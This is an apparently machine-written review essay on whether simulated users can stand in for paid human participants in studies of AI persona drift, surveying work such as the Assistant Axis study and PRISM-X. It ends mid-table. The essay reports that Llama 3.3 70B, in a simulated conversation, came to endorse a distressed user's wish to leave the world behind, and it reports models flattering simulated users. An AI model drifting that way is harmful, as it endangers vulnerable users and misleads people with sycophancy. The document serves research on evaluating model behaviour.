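# Long live conversations with paid participants as a check on simulated partners in studies of AI persona drift

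## What does a live conversation with a paid participant check?

A large language model produces text by predicting what comes next, and it can write as many different characters. Developers train chat models to keep to one character, usually a helpful and harmless assistant. A model's persona is the character it presents, either the default assistant or a role that a prompt assigns, such as a patient tutor or an anxious student. Persona drift is a change in that character during a conversation. The target model is the model whose persona a study tracks.

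Some drift is little more than a looser tone, and some is worse. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) describes a conversation between Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and another language model playing a distressed user. Llama began with cautious offers of help, later told the user that it had never interacted with anyone like them, and finally endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind.

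Drift takes many messages to show, and a study needs many conversations to tell a trend from noise, so researchers commonly give the user's part to a simulated partner, a second model prompted to play a particular person. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when LLaMA-2-70B talked to itself. Simulated partners are also cheap enough for large experiments. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), Leins, Haase and colleagues ran 1,200 conversations to compare ways of keeping a model in character.

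In a live session, a paid participant replaces the simulated partner and talks with the target model in real time. The session may last for hours, or the same person may return for several sessions. Old logs of people chatting with a different model are a poor substitute because they don't show how those people would have replied to the target model.

### How researchers score drift

Researchers need to measure the persona at fixed points in the conversation, called checkpoints, no matter who plays the user. One method is to have human or machine raters judge what the target model writes. Leins and colleagues told their target models to play a student with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) who tells a friend about the school day. The conversations ran to 14 turns, a turn being one user message and the model's reply. At seven checkpoints, four model judges who did not know the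 persona instructions read the latest part of the conversation and rated 18 symptoms from 0 to 3. The averaged ratings are added to give a score from 0 to 54, and a falling score means that the assigned character is fading. *ContextEcho* (2026) adapts the method to programming sessions. The researchers put 25 probe questions to the model at 12 positions in a session, and a judge rates how much the answers still sound like an assistant's.

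A questionnaire is simpler, since the target model fills it in about itself, but it can miss the drift. In *Stable Personas*, Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026) used both a self-report questionnaire and model judges at turns 6, 12 and 18 by their count. For personas with strong ADHD symptoms, the self-reported score barely changed between the first and last checkpoints, rising by 0.20 points on a scale of 36, while the judges' score fell by 3.50.

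Model judges need checking too. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues had five psychologists rate 20 of the models' written accounts of a workday, and the psychologists' average ratings agreed closely with those of the judges (an intraclass correlation of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement). But the psychologists rated only single texts, and in the long conversations, agreement among the judges fell from 0.83 at turn 6 to 0.69 at turn 18. A study can pass this human check on its scoring and still fail a live session's check on its simulated partner, or the reverse.

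The remaining method looks inside the model. As a language model processes text it computes long lists of numbers, its activations, and some directions in the space of these numbers correspond to traits of character. Lu and colleagues prompted models to play 275 roles, from editor to ghost, and recorded the average activations for each role. They did the same for the model's ordinary assistant replies. Their Assistant Axis is the difference between the two:

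*v* = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean activation over the fully played roles)

The model's position on the axis is the projection of a reply's average activation onto *v*. A high value means that the model is close to its default assistant persona, and a decline over the conversation is drift. The calculation requires access to the model's internals, so Lu and colleagues used three open-weight models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. They note that none of these was a frontier model at the time.

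### The Assistant Axis conversations

Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, all frontier models, played the user. Lu and colleagues chose four kinds of conversation (coding help, writing help, therapy-like talk and philosophical discussion of AI) and wrote five user characters for each. Kimi K2 then invented 20 topics per character, which made 100 conversations of each kind, each up to 15 turns long. The model playing the user received the character and the topic. The target model received no instructions and answered as it would answer any user.

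In coding and writing conversations, the target models drifted only slightly and mostly stayed within their usual range, though Gemma moved somewhat further on writing tasks. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well toward the other end of the axis. This result held for all three target models and all three simulated partners. Each point on the curves averages only the conversations still running at that turn, which complicates the results more when the partners are people, because they can leave whenever they like.

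Fifteen turns is also short for programming work. *ContextEcho* reports drift in much longer coding sessions, one of them 1,242 turns, with large differences among the 23 models tested. Coding conversations may therefore be steady only when they are short.

To study what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues turned each of about 15,000 user messages into a numerical summary of its meaning. They then tested how well that summary predicted the position of the model's next reply on the axis, and how much that position had changed since the previous reply. R², the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, was between 0.53 and 0.77 for the position but only 0.10 for the change.

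The two figures are consistent. If the latest user message largely determines *p*ₜ, the position after turn *t*, then the message before it largely determined *p*ₜ₋₁. The change *p*ₜ − *p*ₜ₋₁ therefore depends on both messages, and the latest one alone predicts it poorly. On this reading, the target model has little tendency to keep drifting on its own. The last message roughly sets its position, and the downward curve in a philosophical conversation largely reflects what the simulated partner wrote.

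Part of the high R² may simply reflect the difference between a request for code and a confession, because the messages came from all four kinds of conversation. Lu and colleagues also point out that each user message depends on the conversation so far. If the target model replies warmly to a confession, the partner may follow with a more intimate one, so the model's earlier replies can still matter through their effect on the partner. This makes the choice of partner more important, since a person and a simulated partner may react quite differently to the same warm reply.

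### Who writes the user's messages

The simulated partners had instructions that few people would follow on their own. They were prompted to play a human for the purpose of "evoking interesting persona behavior" in another model. The prompt limited most messages to two sentences and discouraged politeness. When a thread ended, the partner was to continue with something related and end the conversation only as a last resort. Many topics also included an assigned mood, such as exhaustion or a playful interest in speculation.

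A paid participant might get bored after six turns, or ask for a recipe. Lu and colleagues found that technical questions and practical how-to requests keep a model near its assistant persona. In one of their case studies, Qwen began by playing an information broker engaged in insider trading, and a series of ordinary requests for explanations brought it back into the assistant's range. People who mix small practical questions into a conversation about their feelings could well produce a flatter drift curve than a simulated partner that stays on its theme.

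Simulated partners could also lead a study to understate drift. The same prompt told them to keep their personal backstory to a minimum, and emotional disclosure is one of the things that push models away from the assistant persona. Someone in real distress may disclose far more than a simulated partner would. Nobody can tell from the prompt whether the published curves are too steep or too shallow.

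Using three different simulated partners gives some protection against the quirks of any one, but little against faults that all three share, and all three received the same prompt. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* describes a more general worry that, without a human partner, a model's character converges on whatever mode its training reinforced most. Two models talking to each other could develop behavior that a person would never have led either of them into.

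A human read all the transcripts for naturalness, but Lu and colleagues still think the conversations are probably not fully realistic. They write that "a human study replicating our setup would help validate the effects we observed," especially the drift. Anthropic, whose fellowship program supported the work, published a plain-language account that addresses whether the finding would replicate in the real world, but the longer conversations it offers in answer also have a simulated user. No human replication of the setup appears to have come out since.

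The worry is smaller for assigned personas. Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues instructed the simulated partner to listen, ask simple questions and offer no opinions, and the assigned personas still faded. Such a bland partner is very unlikely to have caused this. One proposed cause is that the model's attention to its original instructions weakens as the text after them grows, which should happen whether the partner is human or simulated. A check with human participants is therefore most useful in studies of the default assistant persona where the content of the messages causes the drift.

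### Three claims that can come apart

"The simulation is valid" can mean at least three things, and a live session can test each of them. It can mean that simulated messages resemble human ones, or that simulated partners produce the same drift in the target model as people do. It can also mean only that ranking models or topics by amount of drift gives the same order with simulated partners as with people.

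Suppose a study scores personas from 0 to 100 (the numbers here are invented). With simulated partners, the score falls by 4 points in coding conversations, 21 in therapy-like ones and 27 in philosophical ones. With people, it falls by 1, 6 and 8. The topics rank in the same order, so a researcher could use the simulations to find out which topics to worry about. But the simulations overstate the drift by a factor of more than three. A developer who had decided to step in at a 10-point fall would do so for two of the topics if they relied on the simulations, though none of the falls with people reached that threshold.

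A simulated partner might write messages that readers can't tell from a person's, yet never send the kind that makes the target model drift. A partner with stilted messages could still produce the right average drift by luck.

Simulated users have given misleading results in research on search engines. In *SimEval-IR* (2026), a simple rule-based simulator matched real search behavior about as closely as better simulators did, but its ranking of search systems was almost unrelated to the trusted ranking. In *AutoSim* (2026), the order of the systems was right but their scores were wrong. On one set of searches, a standard quality score was 0.15 with a default simulator's queries and 0.02 with real users' queries, so a system that fell below a modest threshold of 0.05 appeared to be well above it. The scores were too high on searches where real users struggled, and those searches most need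 testing.

Conversation studies show the same split. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people and simulated versions of them judge four chat models. When the simulated users held their own conversations, their overall preferences ranked the models in the same order as the people's did, though ranking only four models is a limited test. But the models flattered and agreed with the simulated users more than they did the people.

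Each claim also needs its own evidence. Transcripts are enough to test resemblance. *SimulatorArena* (2025) gives a model judge one human and one simulated conversation and asks which is the human one, with 50% accuracy as the ideal. It separately measures whether the assistant performs similarly with both kinds of user. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) includes simulator prompts that call for human habits, such as spreading information over several turns. Such prompts may improve the resemblance without changing the drift. To test whether the drift is the same, researchers need a matched comparison, in which people and simulated partners talk to the same model under the same conditions and with the same checkpoints. To test the order, they need to repeat this comparison across several models or topics.

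How much of this checking the Assistant Axis study needs depends on which conclusion one draws from it. Philosophical talk about AI moved models further than coding did with all three simulated partners, which is fair support for that ranking. The simulated evidence is much thinner for the conclusion that everyday conversations endanger users, because that depends on how far the models move.

### In what sense people are the ground truth

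Researchers call a measurement ground truth when they use it as the reference for judging a cheaper one. Live sessions are ground truth only in the sense that a real person writes the messages that a simulated partner would otherwise write. The scores are not ground truth, because a judge that mistakes dry humor for a change of character will do so in both live and simulated conversations.

It also doesn't extend to everyone who uses a chat model. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £12 an hour for an experiment that took 52 minutes on average. In one part, participants were told to talk about their emotional wellbeing for at least two minutes with four models side by side on the screen. One of the therapy characters in the Assistant Axis study is a graduate student who writes to the model late at night, when their therapist is not available. A participant who talks about stress because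 a researcher asked is doing something different from that student, even if every word is sincere. The participant also knows that someone will read the conversation, and may try to say what the researcher seems to want to hear, which psychologists call a demand effect.

*Comparing Spoken Dialog Corpora Collected with Recruited Subjects versus Real Users* (Ai, Raux and colleagues, 2007) studied calls to a telephone service for bus information. It compared calls from recruited subjects in a laboratory setting with calls from the service's real users, because researchers didn't understand well whether the two kinds of call differed. Real users presumably called because they needed to catch a bus.

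Applying results from simulated partners to ordinary users takes two steps, first from simulated partners to paid participants, then from paid participants to ordinary users. A live session with paid participants tests the first step. Finding drift would tell researchers more than finding none. If paid participants move the target model as far from its assistant persona as the simulated partner did, the drift cannot be merely a product of two models talking to each other, and it can occur with people who have little at stake. If the persona holds steady, the simulation may have exaggerated the drift, or the participants may have held back what a troubled person would have typed. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need conversations in which people bring their own concerns.

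## How do simulated partners differ from people in matched tests?

No one appears to have published a matched comparison of people and simulated users on persona drift itself, but researchers have compared them on related questions, such as how much a model flatters its user, how often it completes a task and which of several models users prefer. The results bear on all three claims a live session can test: resemblance, effect on the target model and ranking.

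### PRISM-X: 530 people and their simulated twins

PRISM-X is the closest study to a test of drift. Its participants came from an earlier project, PRISM, in which 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves, wrote how they wanted AI models to behave, and rated replies from 21 models. Two years later, Kirk and colleagues invited them back, and 530 from 52 countries took part.

Each participant talked with four versions of Meta's Llama. The first was the standard model. Kirk and colleagues trained the second on everyone's ratings from the first study, and the third on the same ratings plus a learned code for each participant, so that it could adapt to the individual. The fourth was a standard model with a written description of the participant in its prompt. The four rounds covered a topic of the participant's choice, their values, a controversial issue and their emotional wellbeing.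 In each round, the participant sent one opening message to all four models, labelled neutrally (e.g. "Model A"), then continued a separate conversation with each and ranked them at the end. The experiment produced 8,473 conversations.

Kirk and colleagues then built a simulated twin for each person by prompting GPT-4o with that person's demographic details, values and wishes for AI behavior. In one condition, the twin read the person's four transcripts and ranked the models. In the other, the twin received only the topic, held its own conversations with the four models and then ranked them. This second condition is much closer to how drift studies use simulated partners.

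Kirk and colleagues compared overall preferences by estimating a strength for each model from 1,855 matched rounds. The strengths from twins and people correlated at 0.99 when the twins read transcripts and 0.98 when the twins held their own conversations. Twins that read transcripts reversed people's order for the top two models, though people's first choices barely separated the two.

Agreement with individuals was much weaker. Kirk and colleagues measured it with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings pair by pair. Four models make six pairs. For each pair, one checks whether the person and the twin put the same model ahead, then counts the agreements (*C*) and disagreements (*D*):

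τ = (*C* − *D*) / 6

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and random rankings average 0. The transcript readers averaged 0.22. The twins that held their own conversations averaged 0.11, which means they agreed with their person on about 3.3 of the six pairs, compared with 3 for guessing. They picked the person's favorite model in 32.3% of rounds, compared with 25% for guessing.

People are not perfectly consistent either. Participants also scored each conversation from 0 to 100, and the ranking implied by those scores agreed with their explicit ranking at 0.57. That is a demanding standard for twins that held new conversations, because participants made both judgments about the same conversations, moments apart. A fairer test would have the same person talk to the four models again on another day, which the study didn't do. Different people also often disagree. In *SimulatorArena*,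 when two people wrote a document on the same topic with the same assistant, 78.5% of the pairs gave it different ratings, and 41.9% differed by more than one point on a ten-point scale.

The overall ranking held up because errors about individuals can cancel out. After their own conversations, the twins ranked the model in the first position best in 44.9% of rounds and the model in the last position best in only 7.2%. People ranked the model in each of the four positions best in 23.2% to 28.6% of rounds. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order in every round, so the twins' bias added noise but favored no model. If the order had been fixed, the twins' ranking of the models would largely have reflected their positions.

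### What the twins wrote

A model judge scored the users' messages from 1 to 10 on several traits, including sycophancy (excessive praise and agreement) and relationship-seeking (treating the model as a friend or social equal).

| Trait of the user's messages | People | Simulated twins |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.18 | 3.41 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.22 | 4.43 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.54 | 3.93 |
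| Naturalness | 7.28 | 2.27 |
| Repeating one's own profile | 1.36 | 3.62 |

Messages score higher on naturalness if they are informal, with grammatical slips and terse fragments. People wrote that way, while the twins wrote long, polished messages. The twins also chose safer subjects, such as universal basic income and remote work. Only people brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, or the assassination of Charlie Kirk, which happened after GPT-4o's training data ended.

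The twins also resembled one another far more than people did. Kirk and colleagues turned the messages into numerical summaries of meaning and measured the distance between each pair of users on the same topic. The distances for people and for twins barely overlapped. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely separate ones, was above 0.90 on every topic. The gap was widest for emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most and the twins' stayed close together. In a study of therapy-like talk, a drift curve averaged over a hundred similar simulated conversations would look more precise than it should, because it would leave out much of the variation among real users.

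The four target models' replies to twins scored 0.41 points higher for sycophancy than their replies to people, 0.85 higher for specific detail and 1.25 higher for strong opinions. But they scored only 0.08 points higher for relationship-seeking, even though the twins sought a relationship about twice as much as people did, and the length of the replies didn't change. A large difference between partners can therefore change one trait of the target model and barely affect another.

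### From one turn to the next

Averages over a conversation can't show whether the user and the model push each other along. Kirk and colleagues examined this with a pair of regressions. They first kept the conversations with at least three user turns, 59% of the total. A judge then scored each user message and each reply separately for sycophancy. The first regression predicted the model's score at one turn from two scores at the turn before, the model's own and the user's:

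*M*ₜ = baseline + *a* · *M*ₜ₋₁ + *b* · *U*ₜ₋₁ + error

*M* is the model's sycophancy and *U* is the user's. Including *M*ₜ₋₁ matters because a model that has just flattered its user may well do so again whatever the user writes. The baseline could differ between participants and between conversations, so that a generally warm conversation would not by itself look like influence. With these controls, *b* measures the association between the user's sycophancy and the model's at the next turn. The second regression swapped the two roles.

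When a person's message scored one point higher for sycophancy, the model's next-turn score was about 0.15 points higher (*b* = 0.151). With twins, the model's next-turn score was slightly lower (*b* = −0.084). The model's effect on the user was the same for people and twins, at 0.057, so a more sycophantic model was followed by a slightly more sycophantic user. Each side therefore raised the other's sycophancy only in the human conversations.

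Relationship-seeking showed a similar difference. In human conversations, the user and the model influenced each other, with an effect of 0.139 from user to model and 0.074 from model to user. With twins, the effect on the model was again −0.084, and the twins showed no clear response to the model. Their relationship-seeking depended mostly on their own previous message, and their warmth stayed steady while the model gradually became more distant.

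This is a more serious problem for a drift study than stilted prose. A simulated partner that starts flattering at its second message could raise the score at an early checkpoint, and the negative *b* would then lower the later scores. Both errors would make growing sycophancy look smaller than it is with people. But the twins also disclosed more about themselves than people did, which could exaggerate drift away from the assistant persona.

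The loop is also weak. Multiplying the two coefficients gives 0.151 × 0.057, or about 0.009, so an extra point of flattery from the user comes back as less than a hundredth of a point, not counting what each side carries over from its own earlier messages. Ninety percent of the real users had the lowest possible sycophancy score, so an ordinary conversation has little flattery to amplify. The coefficients are only associations. If a conversation turns to good news, both sides could become warmer without either influencing the other.

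The main limitation is that the conversations were short. Participants had to spend at least two minutes in the four-panel chat, which came to about five turns, while the Assistant Axis conversations ran to 15. Nobody knows whether a positive *b* persists for an hour, fades as the user gets bored, or grows as the user and model build up shared history. PRISM-X gives good reason to expect different dynamics with people, but it doesn't show how large the error would be in a longer study.

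### Customer-service tasks

Task success is easier to score than character, and it can also show whether a simulated user changes what a model does. Two studies used τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent handles requests to an airline or an online shop. A language model normally plays the customer.

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulators playing the customer in the same 165 tasks. The agent was always GPT-5.2. The people received the same instructions as the simulators and then filled in a survey about the agent. Three separate groups of people each covered all the tasks, so people could also be compared with other people.

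Their index of similarity runs from 0 to 100 and averages six scores. Four concern behavior: style, the amount of information in a message, requests for clarification and reactions to errors. For each measured habit, the score is

100 × 2 · min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*)

where *M* is the simulator's rate and *H* is the human rate. GPT-4o was polite in 49.0% of its turns and people were polite in 15.3%, which gives about 48. The other two scores compare the agent's success rates and the survey ratings. One group of people compared with another scored 92.7 on the whole index. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0.

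A simulator can resemble people on one part of the index and not on another. GPT-4o scored 31.5 for style, while groups of people compared with each other scored 87.4. But the agent's success rates with GPT-4o differed from its rates with people by an average of 9.6 percentage points across five levels of difficulty, compared with 8.1 points between two groups of people. GPT-5.1's reactions to errors were quite close to people's, at 88.1, but the agent's success rates with it differed from its rates with people by 17.2 points.

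Most of the general-purpose simulators overstated the agent's success rate. The agent completed 63.6% of tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulators. Zhou and colleagues think simulators create an "easy mode" because they keep cooperating when the agent makes mistakes and supply every detail at once. A simulated customer may open with a full name, email address, order number and date, while a person may write only that they need help with a return.

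Simulations can also get the overall success rate nearly right while getting the rates for easier and harder tasks wrong. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria for 18 of the shopping tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the main simulated customer. They had run each task five times in simulation and chose three tasks for each possible result, from no successes to five. This set the simulated average at 50%, and the average with American participants was 45.2%. But within each difficulty level, the two rates differed by an average of 15.1 percentage points. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks it had never completed in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a 60% success rate in simulation.

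Some of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how Seshadri and colleagues chose them. Five failures in five tries may be bad luck, in which case a sixth try would go better with any customer. The choice of tasks can't so easily explain the fall from 60% to 39%. Zhou and colleagues avoided much of the problem by averaging results over all their simulators to define difficulty.

Results also varied with the participants' dialect. The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and the simulator's error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 for the second. A simulator can therefore pass a human check with one group of participants and do badly with another. The choice of simulator also affected the results. On the full set of shopping tasks, the agent's success rate was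 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5.

Seshadri and colleagues also read 45 failed conversations of each kind to find out who caused the failure. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. People misunderstood instructions or followed only part of them. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would put most of their effort into the agent's execution and little into handling confused customers.

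### Medical advice and trust in an answer

Medical advice depends even more on what users think to mention. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, except for a control group, who used whatever they would normally use at home. When the models received a scenario directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, less often than the control group.

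Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with a prompted language model in place of each participant. The simulated patients scored higher than people, and their results varied less and correlated only weakly with the human ones. The weak correlation makes the simulation a poor guide to where people will fail. A constant gap would be less of a problem, because researchers could subtract it and still find the dangerous cases.

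One reason may be that people often leave out relevant information. In 16 of 30 human conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the first message contained only part of it, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. If simulated patients share what is in their instructions as fully as Zhou and colleagues' simulated customers did, the model's task is much easier. People also failed to use good suggestions. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds of the conversations or more, about twice as often as participants gave one in their final answers.

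Another experiment involved no conversation. Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tried to reproduce Rel-A.I., a 2025 study in which people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and decided whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The part of the study they used had 50 participants and reported reliance rates for 15 conditions, covering five subject areas at three levels of expressed certainty. Wang and Hu put the same printed questions to open models with up to 72 billion parameters.

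The best of the simulated users, Mistral Small, missed the human rates by an average of 22.5 percentage points. It was also inaccurate on differences between subjects, such as whether people trust an AI more on mathematics than on law, with an average error of 8.3 points. Wang and Hu estimate that a new group of 50 people would miss by about 3.5 points. Even assuming that the subject makes no difference would give a smaller error than the simulated users did, at 4.6 points.

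A high rank correlation can hide this kind of failure. Qwen 72B put the 15 conditions in much the same order as people did, with a correlation of 0.87, but its rates were off by 30.9 points. Most of that order comes from the contrast between confident and doubtful answers. People relied on at least 83% of answers that began with confidence and at most 15% of those that began with doubt, so a simulated user that responds to "I'm not sure" will get most of the order right. Ranking topics by drift could have the same weakness. Coding and philosophy may be so far apart that almost any partner would put them in the right order, and that result would be weak evidence about whether therapy-like talk causes more drift than philosophy.

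Wang and Hu's results call for more caution than the others. The original study did not release individual decisions or the exact pairing of questions with certainty phrases, so Wang and Hu had to reconstruct the pairing. They tested no frontier model, and they disclose that AI research agents helped substantially with the experiments and the manuscript.

### What 1,101 people validated

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Google DeepMind researchers, is the most favorable case for simulation, but its results are easy to overinterpret. It measured how often models act in ways that make them seem human, such as claiming feelings, expressing empathy or referring to a body. Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user in 960 five-turn conversations with each of four target models. Judge models counted instances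 of 13 such behaviors, and a word count measured a fourteenth, the use of "I" and similar pronouns.

For the human check, 1,101 people talked for 10 to 20 minutes with one of two versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ibrahim and colleagues had prompted one version to show many of the behaviors and the other to show few. Afterwards, people who had talked with the first version rated it more human-like, at 4 on a five-point scale against 3.25 for the second. They were also somewhat more likely to describe it in words normally used for people.

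This validates the choice of behaviors, because real users see a model as more human when it shows more of them. But the check compared two versions of a model, both with human users, so it can't show whether a model behaves the same way with simulated users. If a model claimed feelings in 10% of its replies to the simulated user and 2% of its replies to people, the check would have come out the same. To test for such a gap, Ibrahim and colleagues could have run their judges on the human conversations with ordinary, unprompted Gemini and compared the counts with those from the simulated conversations.

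For this reason, the check does not cover the findings closest to drift. For nine of the 14 behaviors, at least half of the first appearances came after the opening turn, and once a model had shown one behavior, it was more likely to show others in its next reply. Both patterns could depend on how the simulated user responded. Ibrahim and colleagues tried other simulated users on some of the target models and found that the main categories of behavior kept the same order. This supports the ranking, but the comparison still involved no people.

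Crowdworkers also rated 290 of the simulated conversations and found Gemini's simulated user highly human-like, with a score of 4.46 out of 5. They had no real users to compare it with. In PRISM-X, the twins' messages looked unnatural beside messages from real people on the same topics.

### Would a better simulator close the gap?

Kirk and colleagues describe their simulator as relatively naive. It used GPT-4o, a model from May 2024, and the twins had only a prompt with a personal profile. One might expect newer models to do better.

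Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models were reliably more faithful simulators only within the GPT series, and the gains there were slight. GPT-5 scored 72.4 on their index and GPT-4o scored 71.2. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares simulators with real users in 1,000 logged conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation, while GPT-5.2 with a persona suited to the task wrote 2,102. The comparison is not matched, because the real users talked to different chat models than the simulators did, but that is unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference in length.

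Training a model to imitate users hasn't solved the problem either. UserLM, trained on logs of real users, wrote 90 words per conversation in the same test, much closer to the human figure. In the τ-bench comparison, it scored 62.0, below most of the prompted models, and sometimes opened by introducing itself as the customer-service agent. All four trained simulators in that comparison led to lower success rates than people did. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to trouble following complicated role-play instructions, so the lower rates don't show that the simulators are realistic.

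They also tried to correct a simulator, GPT-5-mini, by adding their findings about human customers to its prompt. In a small test on 50 tasks, some of its habits moved closer to people's, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6 and its error on success rates grew from 18 to 29 points.

The best result comes from *SimulatorArena*, which has 909 conversations between 107 people and nine assistants on mathematics tutoring and document writing. Giving GPT-4o a detailed profile of each user raised the correlation between simulated and human ratings of the assistants from 0.61 to 0.77 for tutoring and from 0.55 to 0.70 for writing. These correlations are fairly strong and cover 27 combinations of assistant and task type. The profiles recorded how long each person's messages were, what the person understood and how they gave feedback. However, they came from the same human conversations that the simulators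 were meant to match. The result shows that a simulator can use such information, but leaves open whether profiles from one group of people would work for another. Drift researchers could find out by building profiles from one set of live sessions and testing the simulators against a second set with new participants.

### Which claims the tests reach

The claim that simulated partners write like people has the most evidence against it. PRISM-X, both τ-bench studies and *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* all found that simulators were too polite, too agreeable or disclosed too much. The simulators ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 and included models trained to simulate users.

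Only PRISM-X checked whether simulated partners affect the target model's character traits in the same way people do, and its simulator was old and only prompted. The τ-bench studies and Bean and colleagues measured task success, which is related but could match between simulated and human users even when the model's persona differs. Wang and Hu's simulated users made isolated decisions and had no target model to influence. The human check by Ibrahim and colleagues doesn't test any of the three claims, though it supports their choice of behaviors to score.

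The evidence is mixed on whether simulated partners produce the same rankings as people. PRISM-X and *SimulatorArena*, which both used a prompted GPT-4o, support using them to rank whole models. Bean and colleagues also used prompted simulators but found only a weak relationship with human results. Wang and Hu, using prompted open models much less capable than frontier models, found that the order matched well but the effect sizes matched very poorly. Simulated partners seem safest for coarse comparisons averaged over many conversations.

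The simulated partners in the Assistant Axis study may well have imitated people better, since they were newer than GPT-4o and their prompt discouraged the politeness that made the PRISM-X twins so unlike people. But they too were only prompted, and one of them, GPT-5, did only slightly better than GPT-4o in the τ-bench comparison, so their possible advantage is a poor reason to skip the human check.

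## What long or repeated conversations with paid people have been run?

Researchers have paid thousands of people to talk with language models for an hour or more in total, usually in short chats spread over days or weeks. They mostly wanted to know how the conversations affected the person, such as whether regular users become lonelier or more willing to take a chatbot's advice. Few measured the target model's persona, and some took steps to keep it from changing.

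No published study appears to have used multi-hour sessions with paid participants to test a drift result first found with simulated partners. The closest existing studies show how much conversation a research team can collect from a thousand people, and researchers could still score some of the transcripts for drift.

### Daily and weekly chats

The largest of these studies, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025), has the same lead author as PRISM-X. It enrolled 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom, 1,996 of whom had at least one conversation. Participants talked with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the model's activations to make it seek or avoid a relationship with the user. At the warmest setting it joked, claimed to have feelings and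 experiences, and showed a friend's interest in the user, while at the coldest it was formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of five settings, one of which left the model unaltered. They also randomized whether participants discussed their personal lives or UK policy, and whether the model could remember earlier days' conversations.

Participants at first rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the gap was 4 points. The warm versions still left people sadder when the week's conversations ended and more inclined to seek AI companionship in the future, but had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. Most of these effects were largest with a moderately warm model, because people liked the warmest one less. Kirk and colleagues also gave 1,506 other people a single session.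 A month later, those who had talked with a warm version were no more interested in AI companionship than the rest, so the increased interest may require repeated contact.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. They compared text with two kinds of voice chat, and compared personal, impersonal and freely chosen topics. The participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages. Those who talked longer each day ended the study lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable with other people, even after adjusting for their scores at the start. But participants chose how long to chat beyond the five-minute minimum, so loneliness may have led to the longer chats. The study also had no control group that went without a chatbot.

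Sessions were longer in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of advice about personal relationships. The 992 participants each had five conversations of 15 to 20 minutes on consecutive days. In one group, the model had no information about the participant. In another it received summaries of their earlier conversations, and in the third it received a profile drawn from a survey. In all three groups, people felt closer to the model with each session and found it more competent and useful, at similar rates. Akbulut and colleagues therefore attribute these changes mainly to repeated exposure rather than personalisation.

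Two smaller studies looked at companion chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a commercial companion app, or playing word games. Only the 78 people who finished in the Replika group are useful for studying a model. The two groups didn't differ in loneliness or social health. Within the Replika group, people who wanted company more at the start saw the chatbot as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported a greater effect on their relationships.

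The other study, *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025), had 110 people who already had a companion on Replika or Character.AI talk once a week for four weeks with Study Bot, a plain chatbot built on GPT-4.1. From the third week, participants' questionnaire ratings of Study Bot began to converge on their ratings of their own companions. This suggests that people can come to treat a research chatbot somewhat like one they chose, which is encouraging for applying results from paid participants to ordinary users. But similar ratings don't prove that people typed similar messages, and these participants were already used to confiding in a chatbot.

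### Hours in total, minutes at a stretch

The table compares these studies with a study of two-hour interviews, described below. The totals are planned conversation time, with two exceptions. The total for Fang and colleagues is the measured daily average of 5.32 minutes multiplied by 28 days, and the total for Guingrich and Graziano is based on the average of 6.6 days a week on which people did their task.

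| Study | People who talked with a model | Total minutes per person | Longest single sitting | Memory between sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | 1,996 | 100–200, plus weekly persuasion tasks | 5–10 minutes, plus any persuasion task that day | Summaries for half, none for half |
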